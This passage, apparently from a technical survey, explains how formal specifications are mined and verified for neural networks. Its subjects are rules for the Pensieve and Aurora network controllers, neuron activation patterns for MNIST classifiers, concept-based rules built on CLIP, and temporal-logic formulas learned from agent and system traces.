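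The team measured the quality of the rules by support and confidence. Support is the share of a controller's records that fall inside at least one box. Confidence is the share of those records that obey every rule that applies, which is the same as AutoSpec's precision. The team compared its rules with those that Eliyahu and colleagues had written by hand for the same two networks. The table gives the results on the test records.

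| Controller | Mined rules: support | Mined rules: confidence | Hand-written: support | Hand-written: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based (reference) | 96% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| MPC (reference) | 59% | 87% | 7% | 84% |
| Pensieve, small | 13% | 99% | 25% | 85% |
| Pensieve, medium | 26% | 97% | 13% | 91% |
| Pensieve, big | 21% | 98% | 18% | 92% |
| BBR (reference) | 74% | 81% | 1% | 38% |
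| Cubic (reference) | 79% | 79% | 7% | 42% |
| Aurora, small | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Aurora, medium | 96% | 100% | 34% | 1% |
| Aurora, original | 99% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The mined rules apply to far more of the references' behaviour than the hand-written rules do, and the team concludes that they encode more of the trusted behaviour. But the comparison puts the hand-written rules at a disadvantage. Eliyahu and colleagues wrote them for extreme conditions, so low support was to be expected. Most of them also specify what the network must do eventually. The team converted them into rules about single decisions to compare the two sets, so a controller that takes a few steps to react counts as breaking them.

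Even on the records used for mining, the references violate rules that came partly from their own behaviour, in 13% of covered decisions for MPC and 25% for BBR. A record in a grouped cell can't violate that group's rule, because the rule allows every output observed in the group. So the violations must come from other cells that the boxes enclose, like the corner of the L.

SpecTRA also works only from the references' logs, so it can't find rules for situations the references never get into. The rules cover 96% of the buffer-based algorithm's records (their support) but at most 26% of Pensieve's. All 30 rules concern buffers below 15 seconds, although the buffer can hold 60, so Pensieve presumably spends most of its time above 15 seconds.

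The rules also allow unhelpful behavior. All 30 permit 750 kbps, so a player that always chose that bitrate, however fast the connection, would obey them all. Only one rule forbids the lowest bitrate. NetNomos, a later system that learns rules from network measurements, filters out rules that aren't semantically meaningful, according to *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking*. SpecTRA has no such filter, so an engineer would have to judge its rules one at a time.

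An output may also be missing from a cell by chance. MPC uses information that the rules leave out, such as the sizes of the coming chunks, so its choice can vary within a cell. If it chose a certain bitrate 5% of the time there, the chance that the bitrate would be absent from 20 records is 36% (0.95²⁰). SpecTRA requires a minimum number of records per cell to reduce this risk, but it doesn't give a statistical bound on the risk.

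### Verifying Pensieve

The team then tried to verify three sizes of Pensieve with α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, allowing ten minutes per rule.

| Network | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve, small | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Pensieve, medium | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Pensieve, big | 1 | 28 | 1 |

Each network therefore breaks most of the rules somewhere, although it obeys them in at least 97% of the covered test records. This is partly because a single rare counterexample refutes a rule. Some counterexamples may also be impossible, as in the hospital experiment. Pensieve's inputs include both the measured speed of recent downloads and the time they took, but the rules limit only the buffer and the download times, so the verifier could combine slow downloads with a high measured speed.

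To examine violations, the team attacked the big network by adjusting its inputs step by step to push it towards an extreme output that a rule forbids. In one case, the buffer is fairly full and only the last download was slow, but Pensieve chooses 300 kbps where the buffer-based algorithm would choose 1,850. In another, the buffer holds a single chunk and the previous download was slow, but Pensieve chooses 4,300 kbps where the buffer-based algorithm would choose 300. The team shows only the buffer level and download times for these cases, so a reader can't check whether the rest of the input is realistic.

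The first case has some independent support. Eliyahu and colleagues checked sequences of decisions with their own tool, whiRL, and found videos of up to 36 seconds that Pensieve would stream at the lowest quality after the first chunk, even though every chunk took less time to download than to play. They suspect that the training reward penalised stalls so heavily that the network became too cautious. They found no sequence of up to eight steps in which it kept choosing higher qualities on a very poor connection, but this doesn't contradict the second case, which concerns a single decision. They also warn that they tested a modified Pensieve, and that some deployed systems override the network when it may choose badly.

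### A rule that a good Aurora network must break

Aurora's single rule requires the network to raise or lower the sending rate under a wide range of conditions. The rule covers nearly all of Aurora's records, and all three versions satisfied it every time. BBR and Cubic violated it in about a fifth of the covered test records.

Aurora easily obeys the rule on recorded data because its output is a number with many decimal places and is almost never exactly zero. Obeying the rule doesn't show whether the network changes the rate in the right direction. Retraining the medium-sized Aurora on the Pantheon conditions cut its reward on the test conditions from 3,274 to 1,380, but both versions obeyed the rule in 100% of the covered test records.

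The whole box includes near-perfect conditions, where a good controller speeds up, and conditions where only one packet in 17 arrives, where it should slow down. Aurora's output changes continuously with its inputs, so if it is positive at one point in the box and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere on the line between them, and the rule forbids zero. Leaving aside rounding, only networks that always speed up or always slow down can satisfy the rule everywhere. α,β-CROWN timed out on all three versions without reaching a verdict on the whole box, but a refutation would not have been a reason to distrust Aurora.

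The closest hand-written rule avoids this problem. It applies only in excellent conditions and requires the rate to change eventually. The reason for the rule is that a sender shouldn't stay stuck at its current rate when the network is clear, and this holds only in good conditions. SpecTRA had the references' decisions but not the reasons for them, so it couldn't determine where the rule should stop applying. The team instead calls the hand-written rule's narrow range conservative and suggests that this is because people wrote it by hand.

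### When the network may know better

The main objection to SpecTRA is that a model that departs from the reference algorithms may be improving on them. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, report that Pensieve beat the best existing method by 12% to 25% on a combined measure of viewing quality. They argue that older algorithms use fixed rules based on simplified or inaccurate models of the network. If so, a specification mined from those algorithms will sometimes mark Pensieve wrong when its choice is better than theirs.

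One of the 30 rules seems to do this. It forbids 2,850 kbps whenever the buffer holds between 4 and 10.9 seconds of video and each of the last three downloads took between 0.2 and 11.8 seconds. Suppose the buffer holds 5 seconds and each of those downloads took 0.2 seconds. Even if all three chunks were at the lowest bitrate, the connection would have carried about 6,000 kbps (4 × 300 / 0.2). At that speed, a chunk at 2,850 kbps would arrive in about 1.9 seconds, before the buffer runs out. A network that chose 2,850 kbps would break the rule but probably give the viewer a better picture.

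In real use, however, Pensieve's advantage over the references is doubtful. Yan and colleagues randomly assigned viewers of a public live-television streaming website to different algorithms without telling them which. In the main analysis of 458,801 streams, Pensieve's viewers spent 0.17% of their time waiting for stalled video, compared with 0.19% for the buffer-based algorithm and 0.25% for MPC, but Pensieve's picture quality was slightly lower than that of either. The researchers conclude that Pensieve did not outperform the simple buffer-based algorithm. They also found that chance variation in such trials is so large that, even with a year of viewing per algorithm, they could not have detected a 20% improvement in stalling.

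This supports SpecTRA's premise to some extent, since the reference algorithms worked well on real connections. But the same trial showed that they can be improved. The researchers' own algorithm, Fugu, keeps MPC's planning but predicts download times with a neural network trained on data from the site. Its viewers waited 0.12% of the time, about half as long as with ordinary MPC, and had the best picture quality of all the algorithms. Some of the decisions behind this improvement could violate rules mined from the buffer-based algorithm and MPC.

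SpecTRA replies to the objection by saying that its specifications are guidance, and it calls them "likely specifications". This is reasonable, but SpecTRA also concludes from the refuted rules that the Pensieve networks may not be trustworthy for practical use. Specifications meant as guidance can't support that conclusion without some evidence that violating them does harm.

A violation means only that the network can make a choice that neither reference made in the cells behind the rule. For video, an engineer can fairly easily find out more by checking whether the whole input could occur, running both references on it, and simulating what happens after each choice. In the team's first case, choosing 300 kbps with a fairly full buffer would give the viewer a few seconds of poor picture. In the second, if the connection carries 500 kbps, a chunk at 4,300 kbps would take about 34 seconds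 to arrive, and with 4 seconds of video in the buffer the viewer would wait about 30 seconds. SpecTRA counts both simply as violations, but only the second would be a strong reason not to use the network, provided the input can really occur.

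## Specifications read from a network's neurons

SpecTRA and AutoSpec write rules as ranges of inputs, which works best when each input has a meaning of its own, such as buffer length or download time. This works less well for images. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each digit as 784 pixels with a brightness from 0 to 1. No range for any one pixel separates a 7 from the other digits, because writing the 7 slightly further left or at a different slant changes many pixels at once.

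Some researchers look for preconditions inside the network. A network that recognises 7s has to give the same answer for many different images, so at some point its neurons must react to them in similar ways. A rule about neurons can then cover images that have few pixels in common. The drawback is that the rule comes from the model it is supposed to check.

### Neighbourhoods around single images

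Specifications usually replace a definition of "7" with a small neighbourhood around one labelled image. The network must give the same label to every image in which no pixel differs from the labelled one by more than a limit ε. The precondition is a box with 784 ranges, one per pixel, each at most 2ε wide.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2023) objects that these boxes almost never contain a new image. In one example, the training image closest to a test image of a 1 differs from it by 0.53 in at least one pixel. Changing that training image by no more than 0.2 in any pixel can make the network classify it as an 8. A box around the training image must therefore have an ε below 0.2 if the network is to classify everything in it correctly, and a box that small can't include the test image.

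This problem is common because moving a pen stroke by one pixel turns some pixels from black to white, which is a change of nearly 1. The largest ε for MNIST in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that even at 0.2, the neighbourhoods cover no MNIST test images. A verifier could therefore prove the network right in a box around every training image without any of the proofs applying to a test image. The proofs would still show that slight noise or tampering can't change the network's answer on the training images, which is what researchers originally designed such specifications to test.

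### From neurons to a pattern

The networks in this work use neurons that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output it if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. A neuron is "on" for an image if its output is positive and "off" otherwise. The 2023 method turns these states into a precondition:

1. Run the network on every training image of one class and record which neurons are on.
2. Choose an agreement level δ, such as 99%.
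3. If a neuron is on for at least that share of the images, require it to be on. If it is off for at least that share, require it to be off. Ignore all other neurons.

The resulting list is called an activation pattern. If σ(x) means that input x produces all the required states, the specification for the digit 1 is

for all x: σ(x) ⇒ the network labels x as 1

The following small network comes from Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four neurons, which we can call a, b, c and d:

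a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b)
d = max(0, 0.1b − 0.5a)

The score for class 1 is c − d and the score for class 2 is d − c, so the network predicts class 1 when c is greater than d. The table shows the neurons' states for five inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | a | b | c | d | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | on | off | 1 |
| (1, −1) | on | off | on | off | 1 |
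| (1, 0) | on | on | on | off | 1 |
| (0, 1) | off | on | off | on | 2 |
| (4, 3) | on | on | off | on | 2 |

For class 1, neurons a, c and d each have the same state in all three examples, while b is off in two of them. At an agreement level of 100%, the pattern is "a on, c on, d off". At 60%, the pattern also includes "b off", and the input (1, 0) no longer matches it. Lowering the agreement level therefore makes the pattern longer and the set of matching inputs smaller.

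Both patterns are easy to prove. The output of d is zero when d is off, and the output of c is positive when c is on. So c is greater than d, and the network chooses class 1 for every input that follows the pattern, including inputs nobody has recorded.

The inputs that follow a pattern can form shapes other than a box. The longer pattern, for example, holds whenever x₁ is greater than x₂ and their sum is zero or less, so its inputs form an endless wedge. This flexibility lets a pattern include images with very different pixel values.

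### What the proofs cover

The main experiment in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* used an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons. The table below shows how many of the 10,000 test images follow the patterns mined from the training images. The totals for all digits are sums of the paper's counts for each digit.

| Agreement level δ | Test images of 1 that follow the pattern for 1 | All test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with a wrong digit's pattern |
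|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 208 |
| 99% | 84% | 78% | 24 |
| 95% | 40% | 29% | 1 |
| 90% | 11% | 8% | 0 |

At δ = 99%, the verifier Marabou proved that the network labels every possible image that follows the pattern for the digit 1 as a 1, including images that don't look like anything. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of 1s, while the neighbourhoods cover none. Only the digit 1 has a complete proof, so the 78% in the table isn't a share of verified images.

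The pattern at δ = 100% covers nearly all the 1s but is too loose to guarantee that label. Marabou found images that follow the pattern but that the network labels as 0, 2, 8 or 9, even when it searched only within 0.2 of a single image. At δ = 100%, the team could also construct images that follow the patterns of two digits at once, but at δ = 99%, Marabou proved that no such image exists.

For other images, the team combined the two kinds of precondition, so the rule had to hold only for inputs that were in a neighbourhood and also followed the pattern. The team chose seven MNIST images with known counterexamples nearby. With the pattern at δ = 99%, the verifier proved the rule for all seven at ε = 0.05 and for six at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the network had 2,568 neurons and the team checked only one wrong label per image. At δ = 90% and ε = 0.12,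 the verifier proved the rule for three of seven images.

The network still mislabels the altered images that made the original checks fail, so these results don't show that it resists larger changes than people thought. The combined specification doesn't apply to those images because they don't follow the pattern. The result helps a user only if the system also checks the pattern in operation and treats any image that doesn't follow it as unverified. At δ = 99%, the system would treat about a fifth of ordinary MNIST test images as unverified.

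### Removing neurons that the proof doesn't need

The mined pattern for the digit 1 constrains 745 neurons. Geng and colleagues suspected that many of these constraints were unnecessary and looked for minimal patterns, in which removing any one constraint would make the proof fail. Their simplest method, Coarsen, removes the neurons' constraints one at a time and reruns the verifier after each removal. It restores a constraint only if the proof fails without it.

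In the small network, Coarsen might start from "a on, b off, c on, d off". It can remove the constraints on a and b, because the proof above uses only c and d. It can't remove "c on", because the input (2, 1) turns both c and d off, which gives the two classes equal scores. But it can remove "d off", since d is always off when c is on. The minimal pattern is therefore "c on", which includes the input (1, 0) that the longer pattern left out.

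One pass is enough because adding a constraint cannot break a proof. However, the verifier must run once for each neuron, so the team also tried two faster methods. StochCoarsen removes random groups of constraints at once. OptAdvPrune uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the network give a wrong answer. If such an input violates the pattern at only one neuron, that neuron's constraint must stay to exclude the input. If it violates the pattern at several neurons, any of their constraints might be needed, so OptAdvPrune keeps them all as a starting point.

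The team tested the methods on the same MNIST network and on a small network that classifies breast tumours. The table shows the results for the digit 1 and for one of the two tumour classes.

| Method | Digit 1: neurons | Digit 1: verifier runs | Digit 1: test coverage | Tumours: neurons | Tumours: verifier runs | Tumours: test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 745 | 1 | 70% | 102 | 1 | 81% |
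| Coarsen | 491 | 745 | 99% | 31 | 102 | 95% |
| StochCoarsen | 559 | 27 | 94% | 42 | 47 | 92% |
| OptAdvPrune | 630 | 18 | 86% | 61 | 1 | 89% |

StochCoarsen seems the best compromise because it gains most of the extra coverage with a small fraction of the verifier runs. The original pattern for the digit 1 covers 70% of the test images here but 84% in the 2023 paper, although the network and agreement level are the same. The gain from removing neurons may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table. The patterns also may not be minimal, because Coarsen keeps a constraint whenever the verifier returns no result within five minutes.

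Geng and colleagues also estimate that the minimal pattern for the digit 1 covers a region a million times larger than the original one. Spread over 784 pixels, this widens the region by less than 2% per pixel, so coverage of test images is a more meaningful measure.

For VGG-19, a large image classifier, the team couldn't verify patterns over the 8,192 neurons it examined, so it tested estimated patterns against adversarial examples. The patterns rejected every one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the patterns also rejected around 60% of the ordinary training images in each class, and the attacks tried only to change the label. An attacker who knew the pattern could try to change the label while preserving the pattern.

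### When a pattern only repeats the network's answer

In the small network, neuron c is on exactly when the network chooses class 1. The minimal specification "if c is on, the network chooses class 1" therefore amounts to "if the network chooses class 1, it chooses class 1". The proof is valid but gives no reason to trust the network.

Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Each constraint that Coarsen removes brings the pattern closer to the full set of inputs the network labels as 1, including those it mislabels. If the network is accurate, such a pattern will cover nearly all the real 1s even if it captures nothing about what a 1 looks like.

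*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that mines rules from neurons. These rules can use numerical thresholds as well as whether a neuron is on or off. The tool's rule for the digit 5 has 100% precision on new images, and a verifier proved it in 15 seconds within a box around the supporting data. But much of this result follows from the rule itself, which applies to the last layer, where each of the ten digits has one neuron. The rule requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and limits eight of the other nine to lower values, so 5 must score higher than those eight digits. Only the comparison with 9 needs more information.

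The tool's rule for the digit 2 uses the preceding layer, which has 32 neurons. After 20 minutes, the verifier had excluded six of the nine wrong digits and run out of time on the other three. The rule covers only 18% of the 2s in the test data. A rule from further inside the network can reveal more about how the network reaches its answer, but is harder to prove. Gopinath and colleagues warned in 2019 that a rule taken too close to the output is uninteresting.

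Even a rule from deep inside the network adds little for an individual image, because anyone who can observe the neurons can also read the network's answer. A user wants to know whether images that follow the pattern really are 1s, and finding out takes labelled data. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* reports that none of the 8,865 test images of other digits follows the 99% pattern for 1, but it also shows a test image labelled 7 on which the pattern for 1 conflicts with the label, so the count may be off by one. Either way, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of images of other digits follow the pattern, provided that new images resemble the test images. This bound is good evidence, but it is statistical and doesn't depend on the proof.

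The same limit applies to recent proofs about circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) check whether a circuit gives nearly the same output as the whole network. They place a copy of the circuit, with the neurons outside it fixed at zero, beside the network and feed both the same input. They then use a verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount.

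Researchers usually test circuits on sample inputs rather than with a verifier. Hadad and colleagues found that only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits they discovered by sampling, depending on the task, stayed close to the network's output throughout a small neighbourhood of inputs. All the circuits found with the verifier did so by construction, and they were only slightly larger. But on MNIST, finding one took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second.

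This is an improvement for anyone who wants to explain a network, because an explanation that fails after a tiny change to the input isn't much use. But a circuit that matches the network also reproduces its mistakes. The proofs cover only neighbourhoods around data points, so they have the same problem with new images as the specifications at the start of this section.

### Translating neurons back into inputs

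When the inputs have physical meanings, a pattern can be turned into a rule that people can judge. Gopinath and colleagues did this for one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which has six layers of 50 neurons. They ran it on 384,221 inputs, recorded which neurons were on in each layer and grew a decision tree to predict the network's advice from those states. They kept each branch on which the advice was always the same as a candidate. With only neurons a and b of the small network, for example, they would keep "a on, b off", which occurs only in class 1, and discard "a on, b on", which occurs in both classes.

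If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method adds the other neuron states in the layer that all the supporting inputs share. If that fails too, it requires the whole layer to match a single supporting input. One candidate for "clear of conflict" had 109,417 supporting inputs, and the team proved a stricter version of it within five minutes.

To express the pattern in terms of the inputs, the team also fixed the states of the neurons in the earlier layers. With the states fixed, max(0, z) becomes either z or 0, so every remaining neuron is a linear function of the inputs. The pattern is then a list of linear inequalities, and an ordinary optimisation program can find a box of inputs that satisfies them all. The team proved 3,600 such patterns, in about a minute each on average.

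One of the boxes led to the rule that the advice should be "clear of conflict" if the intruder's distance is between 31,900 and 37,976, its angle is in a certain range, and the two aircraft's speeds and headings are within given limits. For another rule, the team fixed the intruder's distance, position and heading and found that the speeds then made no difference to the advice. Experts on the system confirmed that such rules were valid and new to them. In these cases the miner produced a rule, the verifier proved it, and the experts used outside knowledge to judge whether it was right. But the rules are very narrow. The first allows only one heading and one speed for the intruder, so thousands of such rules might still cover only a small part of the situations an aircraft meets.

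Patterns can also help prove a rule that a person has already written. To prove that precondition A implies postcondition B, the verifier can prove that A implies the pattern and that the pattern implies B. Each step involves only part of the network. For one ACAS Xu rule, this took seven minutes instead of 31. People judge only A and B, so nobody has to interpret the neurons. Current verifiers need less help with a network this small, but the method might be useful for larger ones.

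### Using mined conditions to predict mistakes

Mined conditions can also help detect wrong answers while the network is running. DeepInfer, which Ahmed, Gao and Rajan introduced in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024), derives conditions on the inputs from the trained network. DeepInfer then uses these conditions to predict whether the network's answer for a new record is correct.

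DeepInfer adapts weakest preconditions, a technique from program verification. Suppose a program computes y = 2x + 1 and the postcondition is y ≥ 7. Working backwards gives x ≥ 3, the weakest condition on x that guarantees the postcondition. DeepInfer similarly works backwards through a network, from a condition on the output through each layer to the inputs. A network's layers mix many inputs, so DeepInfer has to use a simplified representation of them.

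Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 models and reported a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84 for models with high accuracy, which imply a precision of roughly 0.73. DeepInfer was about three times faster than SelfChecker, an earlier tool for the same task. Its conditions apply to the inputs, so a person could read them more easily than a list of neurons.

However, the logic doesn't guarantee that the warnings are reliable, because the postcondition concerns the network's output, and an output can satisfy it and still be the wrong answer. Experiments on labelled data are needed to test whether records that break the conditions are more likely to get wrong answers, and the result may change with the data. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Gopinath and colleagues (2024) found that the results of recent methods for this task were hard to reproduce, and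 that the tools were even harder to run on models other than those their makers had used.

Prophecy uses rules about neurons to label a network's new predictions as correct, incorrect or uncertain. It learns one set of rules from images that the network classified correctly and another from those it got wrong. In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues tried mining such rules from CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions. They used CLIP to tell cars from trucks, recorded 263,168 values inside the model for each of 497 images, and concluded that the rules show potential to capture the logic behind its behaviour.

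The results on new images don't support this. The rule for correct answers had a precision of 67%, but the reported percentages imply that the test set contained 100 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, so 67% of all the answers were correct anyway. The rule for wrong answers identified only 4 of the 49. Both rules had a precision of 100% on the training images, but Prophecy keeps only rules with that precision, and a decision tree can easily find some when it has 263,168 values with which to separate only a few hundred examples. As with AutoSpec, rules chosen because they fit the data need to be tested on new data.

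### Rules in named visual concepts

*Concept-Based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) proposes a logical language for writing specifications about images in terms people can judge. For example, a road-safety expert can judge the rule that a network shouldn't call something a truck if it looks more like an animal with ears than like something made of metal. The expert couldn't judge a rule written as pixel ranges or a list of neurons, such as one requiring neuron 31 to be off for a truck.

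A verifier needs a mathematical definition of "ears" and "metal", which the team takes from a vision-language model such as CLIP. CLIP turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, or vectors, and is trained to give an image a vector close to those of phrases that describe it. The smaller the angle between an image's vector and a concept's vector, the more strongly the concept is present in the image.

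The network under test has its own internal vectors, which aren't in the same format as CLIP's. The team therefore runs both models on the same images and learns a map that converts one kind of vector into the other. If r is the network's internal vector for an image, a linear map gives Mr + m in CLIP's format. Let t₁ and t₂ be CLIP's vectors for "ears" and "metal", both scaled to length 1. "Ears" is then the stronger concept when

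(Mr + m) · (t₁ − t₂) > 0

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is a linear inequality in r. The network's last layer usually computes the score for each class as a linear function of r too. To check the rule "if ears are stronger than metal, don't predict truck", a solver only has to search for an r that satisfies a set of linear inequalities, which is far easier than searching through pixels and every layer of the network.

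Mangal and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and their collaborators had already linked neurons to features that people understand, by using those features instead of classes as postconditions. But their method needs images labelled with each feature, whereas a vision-language model can supply a vector for any phrase.

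This approach answers both objections to activation patterns. People can understand the rule, and because they write it from their own knowledge, the network can fail it for a reason that matters. In exchange, the proof depends on several new assumptions:

- CLIP's vector for "metal" has to match what people mean by the word. CLIP told cars from trucks correctly in 98% of 5,173 RIVAL-10 images, but recognising a whole vehicle doesn't show that it can judge a material or a part.
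- The map between the two models has to be accurate. If it is wrong for some images, the verifier may blame the network for the map's mistake, or prove a rule that the network breaks.
- The scope has to contain the internal vectors that real images produce. The verifier starts from r, not from pixels, so a counterexample is a list of numbers, and there may be no image that corresponds to it.

Even an accurate map shows only that the network's internal vector contains information about metal. The network might recognise trucks by the road beneath them and still satisfy the rule, because images of roads tend to contain metal vehicles.

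The first two assumptions can be tested. People have labelled the images in RIVAL-10 with attributes such as "wheels", "ears" and "metallic", so one can count how often the concept strengths agree with those labels, both in CLIP and after the map. If they disagreed on 5% of images, a formally valid proof of the rule about trucks could still leave the expert's requirement unmet in a noticeable share of cases.

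## Rules about behaviour over time, learned from traces

The specifications so far apply to one decision at a time, but whether an action is right can depend on what came before it. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives an example with an agent, here a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools such as search. The agent received the same question about some code twice and gave the same correct answer both times. In the first run it retrieved code before answering, and in the second it retrieved nothing. A rule about the answer alone accepts both runs, so rejecting the second requires a rule about order, such as "retrieve the code before answering".

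Controllers need such rules too. Most of the hand-written rules for Pensieve and Aurora, for example, concerned what the network must do eventually.

### Two notations for statements about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for programs in 1977, treats a trace as a sequence of steps and records which statements are true at each one. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, LTL and its variants have become the main specification language for agents' plans. LTL adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not":

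- X p: p is true at the next step
- F p: p is true now or at some later step ("eventually")
- G p: p is true now and at every later step ("always")
- p U q: q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that ("until")

For example, ¬delete U approve means "the agent deletes nothing until somebody approves", where ¬ stands for "not".

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the true-or-false statements with comparisons between real numbers, and it can put time limits on the operators. The formula

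G(gap < 5 → F[0,2] speed < 1)

means "whenever the gap to the car ahead is below 5 metres, the speed drops below 1 metre per second within 2 seconds". STL also gives each trace a score, called robustness, for how far it is from breaking or meeting the formula. For "the gap is always above 5", the robustness is the smallest gap in the trace minus 5. A run with a smallest gap of 6 metres scores 1, and a run with a smallest gap of 3 metres scores −2.

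### Searching for the smallest formula

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) presents a method for finding a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula that is true of every trace in a good set and false of every trace in a bad set. Earlier methods filled in templates, as Daikon does, or allowed only a narrow class of formulas.

As long as no trace is in both sets, some formula always separates the good traces from the bad ones. It can describe the first step at which each good trace differs from each bad one, but then it only records the data. Neider and Gavran therefore look for the smallest formula that separates the sets. They measure size by counting each distinct part once, so ¬delete U approve has a size of 4, because its parts are "delete", "¬delete", "approve" and the whole formula.

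The table shows four invented traces of an agent that manages files. The agent does nothing after step 3. The last three columns show whether each formula is true of the trace.

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | ¬delete | F approve | ¬delete U approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | approve | delete | – | true | true | true |
| Good 2 | – | approve | delete | true | true | true |
| Bad 1 | delete | approve | – | false | true | false |
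| Bad 2 | – | delete | – | true | false | false |

The search uses a SAT solver, as Gisolfi's TEA does, but here the solver's task is to find the rule:

1. Start with size n = 1.
2. Write a Boolean formula whose variables describe an unknown LTL formula with n parts. Some variables give each part a label, such as "approve" or U, and others link each operator to the parts it applies to.
3. For each trace, add a variable for every part at every step. Constraints based on the definitions of the operators make it true exactly when that part is true of the trace from that step on.
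4. Require the whole LTL formula to be true at the first step of every good trace and false at the first step of every bad one.
5. Run the solver. If it finds a solution, read off the LTL formula. Otherwise, increase n by 1 and go back to step 2.

In the example, no formula of size 1 or 2 can work, because it can include only one kind of action. Good 2 and Bad 1 have their approvals at the same step, so approvals alone can't separate them. Good 1 and Bad 2 have their deletions at the same step, so deletions alone can't separate those two. A formula of size 3 can join "approve" and "delete" with one operator, but no operator classifies all four traces correctly. At size 4, the solver finds ¬delete U approve or an equivalent formula.

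### What a missing trace lets through

If Bad 2 were missing from the data, the search would stop at size 2 with "¬delete". In LTL, a formula without a temporal operator concerns only the first step, so this rule would let the agent delete anything after that step. If Bad 1 were missing instead, the search would return "F approve", and the agent could delete first and ask for approval afterwards. The search would stop at these formulas because each is the smallest that fits the remaining data.

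A missing good trace can also make the learned formula too strict. A run in which the agent neither asks for approval nor deletes anything is harmless, but it violates ¬delete U approve because "until" requires approval to come eventually. If the good set included such a run, the search would have to find a longer formula. Neider and Gavran's algorithm can also list other formulas that fit the same data. An engineer could then look for a trace that satisfies one formula but not another, label it good or bad, and add it to the data.

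The SAT search is slow on large samples. Neider and Gavran tested it on 192 samples generated from common patterns of LTL formulas, and it often ran out of time when the traces in a sample had more than about 2,000 steps in total. Their second method does not guarantee the smallest formula. It runs the SAT search on small random groups of traces until every good trace differs from every bad one on at least one of the resulting formulas. It then builds a decision tree with these formulas as its tests. With groups of three good and three bad traces, it finished all 192 samples, averaging 21 seconds each. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as those from the full search, though about 70% were the same size.

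Splitting the data can bring back the problem of missing traces. If each group in the example contained only one of the bad traces, the first phase would produce "¬delete" and "F approve", and the tree would combine them into "the first step is not a deletion, and approval comes eventually". This rule fits all four traces, but it accepts an agent that waits a step, deletes, and then asks for approval.

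Neider and Gavran also applied the full search to ZooKeeper, software in which a group of servers elects a leader. A testing tool had found a sequence of messages after which the servers disagreed about who the leader was. The researchers generated 20 traces from this sequence and 20 from a normal one, and they treated the faulty traces as the positive set because they wanted a description of the fault. The search returned ¬recv(2,1) U comm(1), which means that server 1 committed to a leader before receiving any message from server 2. This correctly identifies the difference between the two sequences. But all 40 traces came from these two sequences, so the formula may not describe other ways an election can go wrong. The researchers also had to leave some information out of the traces, since otherwise the search could have returned the obvious answer that the servers had chosen different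 leaders.

### When there are only good traces

When all the recorded traces are good, the formula "true" fits them all, and so does a long formula that allows only those traces. More good traces rule out some of the formulas in between, but they can't show which of the remaining formulas is correct. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that examples of what a rule allows are in general not enough to identify it.

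Researchers who study business procedures often work from event logs, which record what happened but not which behaviour would have been wrong. They use templates from a language called Declare, each defined in LTL. One template, "response", requires that if one activity occurs, another must eventually follow. The miner in *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* (2026) keeps a rule if the log contains at least one example of it and no counterexample, much as Bach does. *Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection* (2026) instead measures how often a rule's trigger occurs and how often the rule holds when it does, so a rule can be kept despite a few violations. A trace without the trigger satisfies the rule only vacuously, and *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) puts such traces in a separate category.

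In the file example, a miner given only the two good traces could keep the rule "no deletion before an approval". It could also keep "every approval leads to a deletion", which has two examples and no counterexample. An agent that had permission to delete a file but left it alone would break the second rule. The traces support both rules equally well, so someone who knows what the approval is for has to choose between them.

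### Mining a safety monitor from simulated crashes

A simulator can supply bad traces that would be too dangerous to collect on a road. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, use one to solve a further problem, which is that a safety formula often refers to quantities the system can't measure. In their first case study, a self-driving car follows another car and must satisfy

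G((d > 5) ∧ (d < 15))

where d is the true distance between the cars. The simulator knows d, but the car has only its sensors and a camera. The researchers therefore mine a second formula, in terms of signals the car can observe, to predict whether the first one will fail:

1. Simulate 2,000 runs with random starting conditions. Record both the true distances and the observable signals.
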